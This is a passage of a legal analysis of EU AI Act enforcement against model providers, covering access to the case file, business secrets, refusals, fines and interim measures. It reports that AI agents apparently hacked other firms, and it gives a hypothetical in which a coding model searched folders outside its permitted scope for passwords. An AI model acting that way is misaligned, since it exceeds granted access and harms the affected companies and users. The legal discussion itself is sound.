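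This is only moderate evidence about how safe a developer's secrets are. A Commission spokesman said the attack had not affected internal systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). An account for public websites is probably easier to break into than a system for confidential investigations. The breach also happened before the Commission had its powers over model providers, and none of these reports mentions AI Office files. Still, the attackers got in through a security tool that the Commission trusted, and even careful staff might not have noticed anything wrong with it.

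At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. That is about 22 times what the attackers took, so copying it should take longer and be easier to notice. But a model with 40 billion weights takes up only 80 gigabytes, so the attackers could have taken all of it.

Most evaluations do not require the Commission to hold a model's weights, and this is the best reply to the industry's objection. If evaluators work on the provider's own computers, there is no second copy to steal, and the extra risk comes from giving a few more people supervised access. Many developers already accept this kind of risk when they run their models on rented machines and let outside testers use them. The Commission has also handled the secrets of rival companies in merger and cartel cases for decades.

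That reply is convincing for access at the provider's site. It does not justify keeping a copy of the model on the Commission's servers, because a leaked model could help someone attack a hospital, a risk that leaked merger files have not posed. The reply also doesn't address the provider's written answers about security, which the Commission has to hold. The Commission could reduce the risk of leaking those answers by reading the most sensitive details at the provider's offices and keeping only its conclusions.

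### What the public does not learn

Other critics think the law protects secrets too well. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies can claim basic features of their systems as proprietary and so obstruct the Act's transparency duties. It was about high-risk AI systems, but providers of general-purpose models have the same incentive. Marking everything as confidential takes almost no effort, and officials then have to work out which claims are genuine.

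Every provider must publish a summary of its training content so that copyright holders and others with legitimate interests can enforce their rights. Margoni and King argue that the Commission's template for this summary leaves too many choices to providers, relies on general descriptions and often does not let readers identify individual datasets. A novelist might therefore read the summary without finding out whether a model was trained on her books. They also doubt that large collections of material from public sources generally meet the legal test for a trade secret. Even if the selection and mixture of the data are secret, this would not justify hiding the name of every source.

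They propose letting an authority decide. The provider would have to prove that specific information is secret and explain why. The authority would release as much as possible and record its reasons so that a court could review them. They take this from *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company that ran the check claimed that trade secrets prevented it from explaining her score. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making such a claim must give the disputed information to a court or authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

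This procedure works less well for model evaluation results than for training data. The woman had a personal right to an explanation under data protection law, and a novelist has rights in her books. A member of the public who wants to know whether a chatbot can write malware has no comparable individual right, only the general right to request documents. The procedure would still be a sensible way to handle a provider's objections to publication.

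The law also gives officials a reason to publish too little. Officials who reveal a trade secret may face discipline, and the EU may face a claim for damages, while the worst likely result of withholding a finding that was safe to publish is a complaint or a lawsuit from a journalist. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and the July 2026 amendments require the AI Office to publish certain decisions about AI systems, including their main content and any penalties. No similar provision requires it to publish the results of a model evaluation.

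Some secrecy about results is justified. Publishing the details of a successful attack before the provider has fixed the problem would help criminals, and a provider that expects every answer to become public will answer guardedly, with its lawyers' help. But neither concern applies to a short summary of the kind Uuk recommended, published after the provider has fixed any serious problem. Article 78 does not forbid such a summary, and the Commission could publish one without waiting for a request.

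## Secrets in the case file

Before the Commission can fine a provider, it has to show the provider the evidence. Some of that evidence may come from a rival or a customer that wants to keep it secret. Handing over everything would reveal one company's secrets to another, but if the Commission holds back too much, the provider can't defend itself properly and a court may later overturn the fine.

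Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to see their own file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy. In Articles 7 to 9 of the 2026 Implementing Regulation, the European Commission set out how it will reconcile access with secrecy.

The Commission does not appear to have reached this stage with any developer. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. But the only formal steps known so far are requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a preliminary tool before formal proceedings. If a case followed, the hacked companies' server logs would be obvious evidence, and those companies might not want an AI developer to read them.

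### The provider's reply

Once the Commission has built a case, it sends the provider its preliminary findings, which explain what it thinks the provider did wrong. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. CMS reported that the March 2026 draft allowed as few as 14. The Commission can extend the deadline for good reasons, but it may ignore anything that arrives late.

The reply must be in an official EU language, and supporting documents in any other language need a translation. A Chinese developer whose engineers keep their records in Chinese could spend much of the three weeks on translation.

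The reply can't be longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words of English in total. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are of reasonable length.

Still, this 50-page limit is stricter than those in two earlier regulations on which the Commission modelled these articles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/814* (2023), which covers cases under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the most powerful digital platforms, allows a reply to be as long as the preliminary findings if those exceed 50 pages. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023), which covers cases under the Digital Services Act (DSA), has a 50-page limit but lets a company ask for more if the issues are particularly complex. The 2026 Regulation has neither option, so a developer that received 200 pages of findings about its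 safety tests would have 50 pages to answer them.

### What the provider can read itself

A provider can request access to the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets a copy of every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out.

The Commission has a strong reason not to black out too much. In *Solvay SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), a competition case, the Court of First Instance ruled that the Commission cannot support a charge with incriminating documents it did not disclose to the accused company. If the Commission blacks out the passage that proves an infringement, it may therefore be unable to use that passage as evidence.

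Documents that the findings don't mention can matter just as much. For example, the file might contain a second evaluation in which the model behaved well. The provider's own staff normally can't see a document like that, but its outside advisers can.

The Regulation bars even the advisers from seeing internal papers, letters and confidential information belonging to the Commission, the scientific panel, the AI Board or national authorities. A provider therefore has no right to find out whether panel members disagreed about a test result. The Commission may still disclose and use such material if it is necessary to prove an infringement, but no matching exception covers material that would help disprove one.

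This exception appears in the paragraph on official documents, so it does not clearly allow the Commission to reveal a company's business secrets. To reveal those, the Commission would need to use the separate procedure for overriding a claim of secrecy.

### What outside advisers can read

The Regulation deals with the conflict mainly by letting a few outsiders read the whole file. The Commission must give unredacted access to a limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider. The provider has to send the Commission their names in advance, and the Commission adopts a decision with terms of disclosure that bind each of them. The advisers:

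- must not be employees of the provider at the date of that decision, which excludes in-house lawyers and engineers;
- may not pass on the documents, or what they contain, to anyone who has not signed the terms;
- may use the documents only for this case or for related proceedings about the AI Act;
- may have to read some or all of the documents at the Commission's premises.

If an adviser takes a job with the provider or with another company active in the same markets during the investigation or in the three years after it ends, the adviser and the provider must promptly inform the Commission. The adviser must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the secret documents and will keep the contents confidential.

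Advisers must report a new job but remain free to take one. The duty covers only employment and similar arrangements, so a technical expert who stays at a consultancy and starts advising a rival developer does not have to report it, although the terms of disclosure still apply. The Regulation sets no penalty for an adviser who leaks secrets, so the injured company would probably have to sue under trade secrets law.

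Outside advisers may find it harder to defend an AI developer than to defend a company accused of fixing prices. An economist can usually analyse a rival's prices without much help from the client. But only the people who trained a model may know why it behaved as it did, and the advisers can't show them the secret evidence. An outside expert might notice a strange pattern in test logs without realising that it comes from a fault the developer has already fixed.

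Within a week of getting access, the advisers can request a redacted version of a further document to show the provider, or ask the Commission to admit more outside advisers. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases where this is indispensable to the provider's right to be heard. It then asks the company that supplied the document to consent. If that company refuses, the Commission decides the terms itself.

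### Withholding documents from the advisers

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold or partly redact a document even when only the outside advisers would see it. It must first find that the likely harm to the company that supplied the document outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

The Commission might need this power in a cybersecurity case, for example if it accuses one developer of protecting its model weights poorly and compares it with its rivals, using the answers that about ten developers gave in 2026. Keeping a rival's account of its own security weaknesses on an outside expert's laptop would be dangerous. The accused developer could probably defend itself with a summary of its rivals' security practices.

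The test expressly covers harm to the company that supplied the document, but not harm to the public. Public harm would be the main worry if the document contained working instructions for attacking a power grid. The Commission could still rely on Article 78, which protects public security, or let the experts read the document only on its premises.

Another exception is much easier to use because it does not require exceptional circumstances. The Commission may at any time give access to redacted documents, instead of giving the advisers the full versions, to avoid "a disproportionate delay or administrative burden". A provider could argue in court that the redactions had prevented a proper defence, but it might not win. In *Varec SA v Belgian State* (2008), a dispute over a public contract, the European Court of Justice also had to balance the parties' right to see and answer the evidence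 against the protection of business secrets.

### How a company claims secrecy and can lose the claim

When the Commission obtains documents for proceedings it has opened, it must tell the companies that supplied them that the accused provider may get access to them. A company that supplies documents voluntarily agrees to this, so it can't give the Commission damaging evidence on the condition that nobody on the provider's side sees it.

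The Commission can require a company to identify what it considers secret, and from whom. It can also set a deadline for the company to:

- justify its claim for each document or part of a document;
- supply a version with the secrets blacked out;
- describe briefly what each blacked-out passage contains, without giving the secret away.

If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A company that marks every page "confidential" therefore risks losing protection for the few pages that need it. The work could be a heavy burden for a small company with thousands of pages of logs.

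The Commission can also reject a properly made claim if it decides that the information is not secret or that there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It must then tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can disclose the information only after adopting a decision that gives reasons, notifying the company of it, and waiting at least one more week.

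These periods can use up the whole 21-day minimum for the provider's reply, which the Regulation does not link to the date when the provider gets access to the file. Suppose the advisers get access on the first day and take their full week to request a document for the provider. The owner objects at the end of its week, and the Commission then has to wait another week before disclosing the document. The 21 days would then be over, even if the Commission made its decisions instantly. The provider should ask for an extension as soon as it expects this delay, and the Commission would find it hard to justify a refusal.

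### An example with a customer's test logs

In a hypothetical case, a small software company sells a coding assistant built on an AI developer's model. The developer's documentation states that the model stays within the folders it is given, but in the company's tests it repeatedly searched other folders for passwords. The company complains to the AI Office and attaches 2,000 test logs. The Commission opens proceedings and cites 40 of the logs in its preliminary findings.

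The developer wants to read the logs because it suspects that the company itself instructed the model to search widely. But the developer also sells a coding assistant, and those instructions are the most valuable part of the company's product.

The Commission can use Article 91 to compel only model providers, so the company supplied its logs voluntarily. Anyone who supplies documents voluntarily is treated as agreeing to access. Strictly, that rule covers only documents obtained for proceedings already open, and this complaint came before any were opened. The company would still be unwise to rely on that gap, because the advisers' right of access covers all documents on the file.

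The Commission asks the company to justify its claims and black out its secrets. If it does so and the Commission accepts the claims, the likely result is:

| Material | The developer | Its outside advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and the model's actions in the 40 cited logs | Can read | Can read |
| The company's instructions in the 40 cited logs | Gets a short description | Can read |
| The other 1,960 logs | Normally cannot read | Can read |

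Suppose the advisers find that in 15 of the 40 logs, the company had told the model it could look anywhere. They can point this out to the Commission but can't tell the developer what the instructions said. They would presumably have to make this argument in a confidential version of the reply that their client doesn't see, but the Regulation doesn't explain how to do this.

The advisers may need help from the developer's engineers to show that the instructions caused the searches. The advisers could ask the Commission to let the developer see one of the instructions, and they would have a good argument that this was indispensable if the case depended on it. The company could object, and the Commission would have to decide whether to override it. The Commission might find it simpler to drop those 15 logs and rely on the other 25.

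The company's instructions may not be entirely secret from the developer. If the company used the model through an API, the developer may have its own records of the same requests, and the redacted logs could help it find those records. The developer is not allowed to use logs from the file to sue the company for breaking its terms of service, but this restriction does not cover the developer's own records.

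If the company misses the deadline for supplying redacted versions, the Commission may treat the logs as not confidential and let the developer read the instructions too. The company has no equivalent right to read the developer's documents. As a complainant, it is entitled only to give its views before the Commission closes the case without a fine.

### What the Commission borrowed from competition law

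Companies accused of forming cartels or abusing their market power have long wanted to see documents that the Commission obtained from their rivals. According to an article published by PYMNTS, they can request access to the file after the Commission sends its formal charges, but not to business secrets or internal documents. The 2026 Regulation follows the same basic pattern. PYMNTS says that preparing redacted versions in competition cases is often arduous, and AI developers can probably expect the same.

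In the AKZO judgment (case 53/85), the Court of Justice required the Commission to hear the company that owns the documents, adopt a reasoned decision and leave time for a court challenge before disclosing anything. The Article 9 procedure for overriding a secrecy claim follows these steps closely, with an objection period, a reasoned decision and a one-week wait.

Under AKZO, the Commission may not give the accused company's business secrets to a complainant. Its rule on giving a complainant's secrets to the accused company is less strict, because only the accused company has to defend itself against a fine. This is why the developer's advisers in the example can read the software company's instructions.

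The European Court of Justice returned to the AKZO procedure in case C-36/92 P, which concerned the transfer of a company's document to national authorities. It explained that the company should raise its secrecy objection against the decision to disclose the document, not against the order to give it to the Commission. By the same reasoning, a developer can't refuse to answer the AI Office on the ground that a rival's lawyers might later read the answer.

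Full access for outside advisers came later. The law firm Linklaters reported that the Commission added it to the DMA rules in a major rewrite of its December 2022 draft. The Commission adopted those rules in April 2023, used the same system for the DSA two months later, and then copied it almost word for word into the 2026 Regulation.

In competition cases, companies have the safeguard of a hearing officer, independent of the investigating team, who deals with disputes over secrecy. The European Court of Justice's *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017) arose from such a dispute, over how much of a cartel decision the Commission could publish. The 2026 Regulation does not mention a hearing officer, so the officials who want to use a document as evidence may also decide whether it is secret. A company that disagrees can go to the General Court, but bringing a case does not by itself stop the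 disclosure. To stop it, the company would also need an urgent court order, possibly within a week.

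## What happens when a developer refuses

A developer that objects to a demand can refuse it, answer only part of it, or comply while asking a court to annul it. Refusing is risky because the AI Act treats refusal itself as an infringement. The Commission can fine a developer for withholding its test results even if the results would have shown that it had followed every other rule.

### Secrecy is not a ground for refusal

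Articles 91 and 92 contain no exception for trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists punishable conduct, including failing to answer a request and failing to give access to a model, and that list contains no such exception either. A provider that fears a leak can ask for a safer way to hand over its secrets, but it can't withhold them.

Legal advice is a partial exception. In *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), a competition case, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may not demand a company's confidential correspondence with an independent lawyer about its defence. The lawyer must be entitled to practise in Europe, and in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010) the Court refused to extend the protection to in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, an American developer might have to hand over a memo from its own legal department,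 or from a law firm in New York, warning that its safety tests were inadequate.

### Objections that might succeed

Competition cases are the best guide to the other objections, because there too the Commission demands information from companies it may later fine. The EU courts based much of this case law on general principles, such as the rights of defence, which apply to the Commission in any field.

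A provider can object that the requested information is not necessary. In competition cases, the courts ask whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it sent the request, that the information would help it decide whether a suspected infringement had happened. This test gives the Commission broad discretion. The Commission has more discretion under Article 91 because it does not have to suspect an infringement.

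The provider can also argue that the demand is disproportionate. Article 91 mentions proportionality only for requests from the scientific panel, but proportionality is a general principle of EU law and applies to other requests too. The argument rarely succeeds if the company's only objection is the amount of work. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice upheld a long and laborious request to the American chip maker because the investigation was complicated enough to justify it.

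A provider's proportionality argument should be stronger against a demand for a model's weights when API access would be enough for the test. The provider would be wise to offer that access at once, because a court will have more sympathy for a company that proposed a workable alternative than for one that only refused.

A third objection is that the answer would be an **admission**. In *Orkem v Commission* (case 374/87, 1989), the Commission suspected a cartel among plastics producers and questioned one of them, the French company Orkem. The Court of Justice ruled that a company must supply facts and existing documents even if they help to prove the case against it. But the Commission may not force it to give answers that amount to an admission, because the Commission must prove the infringement. The Court therefore allowed factual questions about meetings between the producers, and annulled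 questions that would have made Orkem explain how they had shared out sales.

This protection should carry over to the AI Act, at least where the Commission may impose a fine. It protects very little, though, because a competent official can usually rewrite a prohibited question as several permitted ones. For example, the Commission may not ask a developer to explain why it released its model without adequate tests, but it may ask for a list of every test of the model's hacking skills, with dates and results.

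*Orkem* is even less useful against a demand for access. A model's weights exist whatever the developer says about them, so they resemble a document more than a confession. (A provider who is an individual would have a broader right to silence. In *DB v Consob* (2021), a case about insider dealing, the Court of Justice recognised such a right for people facing punitive sanctions and distinguished them from companies.)

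**Inadequate reasons** are a better ground. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Commission sent cement producers a very long questionnaire more than two years after it first inspected companies in the industry. The Court of Justice annulled the decision requiring answers because it described the suspected infringement in vague and generic terms, although the Commission by then knew enough to be precise. A company needs clear reasons to judge whether the questions are necessary, and the courts need them to review the request.

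The duty to give reasons comes from the EU treaties, so it applies to the AI Office. Article 92 also expressly requires reasons for a request for access, while Article 91 requires the Commission to state only a legal basis and a purpose. How much detail the Commission owes will depend on how much it knows. In the letters of August 2026, sent in the first month of enforcement, it probably only had to name the duties it was checking. A demand in 2028 for the source code of a model that officials had been studying for a year would need a much fuller explanation.

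A developer that wins on this ground may gain little. HeidelbergCement won its case five years after the Commission's decision, when the Commission had already closed the investigation, and suing had not suspended the company's duty to answer. If the Commission loses early enough, it can send the same questions again with better reasons.

The last of these objections concerns how the Commission handles **sensitive documents**. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20, 2023), the Commission had ordered Facebook's Irish company to hand over all internal documents containing certain search terms. Facebook complained that phrases as ordinary as "big question" would bring up employees' medical and other private information. In 2020 the President of the General Court suspended part of the order until the Commission set up a special procedure for such documents. The Commission then adopted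 a procedure in which Facebook placed them in a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them with Facebook's lawyers present before adding any to the file. The General Court upheld the order in 2023, and Meta appealed to the higher court, the Court of Justice.

The case helps an AI developer most directly if the Commission asks for employees' messages or customers' chatbot conversations, which contain many private details. The developer could also use it by analogy to ask that officials inspect the model's weights at the developer's premises. The analogy isn't perfect, because *Meta* concerned people's privacy, not commercial secrets. Even if it holds, it only changes how the Commission sees the material.

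### The right to be heard first

The AI Act itself gives providers one more argument. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a provision that gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order and to inform the company of its legal remedies. Unless the matter is too urgent, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand.

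An access decision is a decision in the ordinary sense, so the Commission should normally hear the provider before adopting one. If it doesn't, and the matter isn't urgent, the provider would have a good argument for annulment. It is less clear whether a request for information counts as a decision, because it only prepares for later measures. The Commission would be safer treating the ten days for hearing the provider as compulsory for access decisions, even though this gives the provider advance notice of an evaluation.

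### The size of the fine

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is the same whether the provider fails to answer, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, fails to give access, or breaches the Act's substantive rules.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum fine as a share of turnover |
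|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for a small developer than for a large one. Under Article 99, which covers AI systems, the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101 has no such rule for model providers, so a start-up can rely only on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

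Article 101 does not contain the lower ceiling that Christoph gives for refusing information or access, which is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure matches a provision on misleading answers about AI systems, which may explain the mistake. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the lower ceiling would reduce the maximum fine from €600 million to €200 million.

Other EU laws treat a refusal as a lesser offence. The Digital Services Act, for example, caps fines at 6% of turnover for breaking its main rules and 1% for failing to answer the Commission's questions. The AI Act sets the same ceiling for both, which makes sense for a technology that officials cannot judge from outside. The Commission may still fine a late answer less heavily than a dangerous release, since it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account any commitments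 the provider made under the Code of Practice.

A fine requires intention or negligence, which will seldom be hard to show after an open refusal. A developer that refused on its lawyers' advice could probably still be fined. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot avoid a fine merely because a lawyer told it that its conduct was legal.

The Act does not let the Commission fine a model provider for each further day it fails to respond. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules on setting the amount of a penalty, and the 2026 Implementing Regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits, but neither gives the Commission the power to impose them. These references appear to be left over from other laws, and a court is unlikely to accept them as a basis for such a penalty.

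The Commission can partly get round this by issuing a second order. Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, and Article 93 lets the Commission request measures that make a provider comply with Article 53. If a developer ignored a request for information, the Commission could order it to cooperate and then fine it separately for ignoring the order. Each round would take months, since the Commission has to send preliminary findings and wait for a reply before it imposes a fine.

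### Orders to change or withdraw a model

A wealthy developer might decide to pay a fine and keep its secrets, but it would find the loss of the European market harder to accept. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, cooperation and the appointment of an EU representative;
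- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

A developer that refuses access makes the second kind of measure harder to impose, because that measure depends on an evaluation. The Commission could still evaluate the public version of the model through an ordinary account, and might find enough to justify an order. But if the danger lies in what the model can do without its filters, the refusal may leave the Commission unable to require a fix.

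Article 93, as worded, does not make restriction or withdrawal depend on an evaluation. A developer that blocks the milder measure may therefore leave the Commission with only more severe ones. Whether the Commission could justify withdrawing a model would depend on what else it knew. Withdrawal might well be proportionate if hospitals had reported attacks carried out with the model and its developer would not let anyone examine it, but it would be excessive as a punishment for a missing copyright policy.

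On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He did not announce an order to do so.

A provider of a model with systemic risk may be able to avoid such an order by offering commitments. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before it requests a measure, and if the provider then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. The commitments must reduce a risk, so it would not be enough for a developer to offer only to answer the Commission's questions, which it already has to do.

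### Interim measures

Withdrawal under Article 93 may come too late if a model is already causing harm. In Article 5(3) of the 2026 Implementing Regulation, the European Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must find that the evidence points at first sight to the provider having infringed the Act (a prima facie finding). The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

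A refusal could establish the infringement needed for interim measures, but not the urgency. If a developer refused to let the AI Office examine a model for a routine check, it would plainly have broken the Act, but the Commission could not order interim measures because nothing would suggest that anyone was in danger. The Commission could order them if security researchers had just shown that the model could shut down a water plant.

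Article 5(3) sets no maximum length for an interim measure and no penalty for ignoring one. It covers only the period before proceedings open, although an emergency could just as easily arise afterwards. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring measures under Article 93, so the Commission would be in a stronger legal position if it based an urgent order on both Article 5(3) and Article 93.

### Whether the Commission exceeded its powers

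A developer facing an interim ban or a demand for its weights could argue that the Commission supplemented the legislators' AI Act when it wrote the Implementing Regulation. Article 291 TFEU allows a law to empower the Commission to set uniform conditions for implementing it. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about the European job-search network EURES, the Court of Justice explained that an implementing act may add detail to the law but may not amend or supplement it, even on minor points.

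The argument is weak when applied to model weights. Article 92 mentions source code only as an example of the technical means the Commission may use, and requires the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements. Weights are also the main part of a model, so it would be strange for a list of ways to access a model to exclude them. The developer could reply that legislators who wanted to cover such a valuable asset would have named it. This is a fair point about the drafting, but a court would probably treat access to weights as a detail of a power the Act already grants.

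Access to hosting infrastructure is a little more doubtful, because a server isn't part of a model. The Commission would have to argue that access to the server is a technical means of reaching the model. That argument is convincing if officials want to check which version customers are using, but less so if they want to inspect the data centre.

The objection to interim measures is much stronger. The Implementing Regulation cites as its legal basis Article 92(6) of the Act, which covers evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that takes a product off the market before any proceedings begin is hard to fit under either article. When legislators wanted the Commission to have interim powers over online platforms, they wrote those powers into the text of the Digital Services Act and the Digital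 Markets Act.

The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so Article 5(3) only sets out how to do this quickly. It could also rely on *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). There, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because it could not do its job properly without them. But the Court also required such measures to be temporary, a requirement that Article 5(3) does not contain.

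A provider that won this argument might gain little. The Commission could instead restrict the model under Article 93, and could skip the prior hearing if the matter was urgent. The provider would benefit mainly because the Commission would then have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, which is harder than showing a likely infringement and an urgent risk.

The deadline for a direct challenge to the Implementing Regulation passed in October 2026, a little under three months after its publication. A provider can still challenge the disputed provision under Article 277 TFEU if the Commission uses it against that provider.

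### Court review and time limits

Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that this applies to all the Commission's decisions under the Act. The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so under Article 101 they can replace the Commission's figure with a higher or lower one.

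A provider normally has two months, plus ten days, to challenge a demand in court. If it clearly could have done so but waits for the fine instead, the courts will probably not let it challenge the demand when it contests the fine. The title of the August 2026 letters makes a challenge harder, because in competition law a company can't challenge a "simple request". A provider that has to answer under Article 91 can probably go to court, but a cautious company would first ask the Commission in writing whether the letter is binding.

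Challenging the demand in court does not suspend it. The developer must separately ask the President of the court for a suspension, and show that its case is plausible and that having to comply before the judgment would cause serious harm that the judgment could not repair. The inconvenience of answering questions would not be a strong argument for such harm, but an order to send model weights to an outside computer would be, because no judgment can make copied weights secret again.

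A developer that refuses access will rarely avoid a fine because the time limit has passed. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if the conduct continues, the five years begin only when it stops. Every request for documents, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. For example, if a developer refuses access until 1 March 2028 and then grants it, the Commission has until 1 March 2033 to fine it for the delay. If the Commission keeps investigating, it has until 1 March 2038, and longer if the case goes to court.

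### What the Commission may conclude from a refusal

In anti-dumping investigations, the Commission examines whether foreign goods are being exported to the EU at unfairly low prices, and sends the exporters questionnaires about their prices and costs. If an exporter withholds necessary information or obstructs the investigation, Article 18 of the EU's anti-dumping regulation lets the Commission decide on the basis of the "facts available", which may be figures from the European companies that complained. The result may be less favourable to the exporter than if it had cooperated.

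When an exporter stays silent, this rule lets the Commission fill the gap with the best evidence it has, often from the exporter's rivals, without presuming guilt. The threat works because most exporters would rather have the Commission use their own figures.

The AI Act has no rule for models that lets the Commission treat a developer's refusal to answer as proof of what the answer would have shown. If a developer won't explain how it guards its weights, the Commission can fine it for not answering, but can't conclude from the silence alone that the weights are poorly guarded. This follows from the presumption of innocence, which protects companies facing heavy fines as well as people. The Implementing Regulation has one limited rule of this kind, under which a company that fails to justify a claim of secrecy can lose that claim, but the rule doesn't concern whether a model is safe.

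The gap creates a bad incentive. If the developer with a turnover of €20 billion truthfully admits that its security is very poor, it risks a fine of up to €600 million. If it refuses to answer, it also risks up to €600 million, but its poor security remains unproven and its customers may never hear of it. A company with a great deal to hide might therefore do better to refuse, although one with nothing to hide should answer. The company would lose that advantage if the Commission proved the security failure some other way, because it could then be fined for both the failure and the refusal.

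The EU courts allow the Commission to draw conclusions from a company's silence if it already has evidence that calls for an explanation. In *Aalborg Portland v Commission* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice accepted that such evidence can be enough to prove a point if the company does not explain it. So if a whistleblower supplied a log showing that a stranger had downloaded a model's weights, and the developer declined to comment, the Commission could probably treat the theft as proved.

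Silence is also risky for a provider that has neither signed the Code of Practice nor followed a European standard, because it has to show its compliance in some other way. The Commission could treat a failure to do so as a breach of Article 53 or 55, which comes close to a presumption of non-compliance.

It is less clear that legislators should copy the anti-dumping rule in full. A rival's costs are a rough guide to an exporter's, but nothing comparable can substitute for testing a particular model, and it would be absurd to assume that every unexamined model can make biological weapons. A narrower rule would be more sensible. If a provider refused access, the Commission could assume the worst plausible capability when deciding which safeguards to require, but it would still have to prove an infringement before imposing a fine.

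### Stronger powers over AI systems

In July 2026 EU legislators gave the AI Office much stronger powers against uncooperative companies, but only for AI systems. The new Articles 75a to 75d, published on EUR-Lex, apply to systems that the AI Office alone supervises. These usually include a chatbot if the same company developed its underlying model.

| Power | Models (Articles 91 to 93 and 101) | AI systems (Articles 75a to 75d) |
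|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The provider must answer | Voluntary after a simple request, compulsory after a decision |
| Inspections | None | Remotely or at business premises in the EU, where officials can question staff, copy records and seal rooms |
| Orders to keep records | None | All data and documents needed to assess compliance |
| Maximum fine for ignoring a binding demand | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same |
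| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help and can call the police. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether it is needed or ask for the AI Office's file. The AI Office can also recover the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules.

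The daily penalty is designed to make a company give in quickly. A company with a turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, and 5% of that is about €2.7 million. At that rate, the penalties would take 219 days to equal the €600 million maximum fine. The number of days is the same for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The penalty's timing matters more than its total, because the amount owed grows with every day of delay, while the fine for withholding a model is uncertain and perhaps two years away.

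The power to order a company to keep records may prove just as useful. AI agents produce huge logs, and companies delete them to save money. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to stop deleting logs about a chatbot before the Office has decided what to ask for, but it has no such power over the model inside the chatbot.

The AI Office might be able to use these stronger powers to learn about models too. It may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purpose of the AI Act, but that includes the Act's rules on models. If inspectors checking a chatbot found a report showing that the developer had hidden a failed safety test of the model, nothing in Article 75a would clearly stop the AI Office from acting on it.

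But it could not use the chatbot as a pretext. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors, before an earlier search, about a separate suspicion that the search did not cover. An inspection of a chatbot must concern the duties that apply to the chatbot itself, which are fairly narrow for now. The rules on high-risk systems begin to apply only in December 2027, so until then the relevant duties are mainly the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules.

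It is not obvious why the legislators left models out of the inspection powers. The Commission presumably had at least as much need to enter the offices of a company whose model might help someone build a weapon as to enter Facebook's. The most likely explanation is that the rules on models date from 2024 and the 2026 amendments barely dealt with the supervision of models, whereas the new powers over systems had to replace those of national authorities, which already included inspections.

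The Commission is still working out the procedure for AI systems. It published a draft on 12 October 2026 and took comments until 9 November (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). As with models, investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years.

### Developers outside the EU

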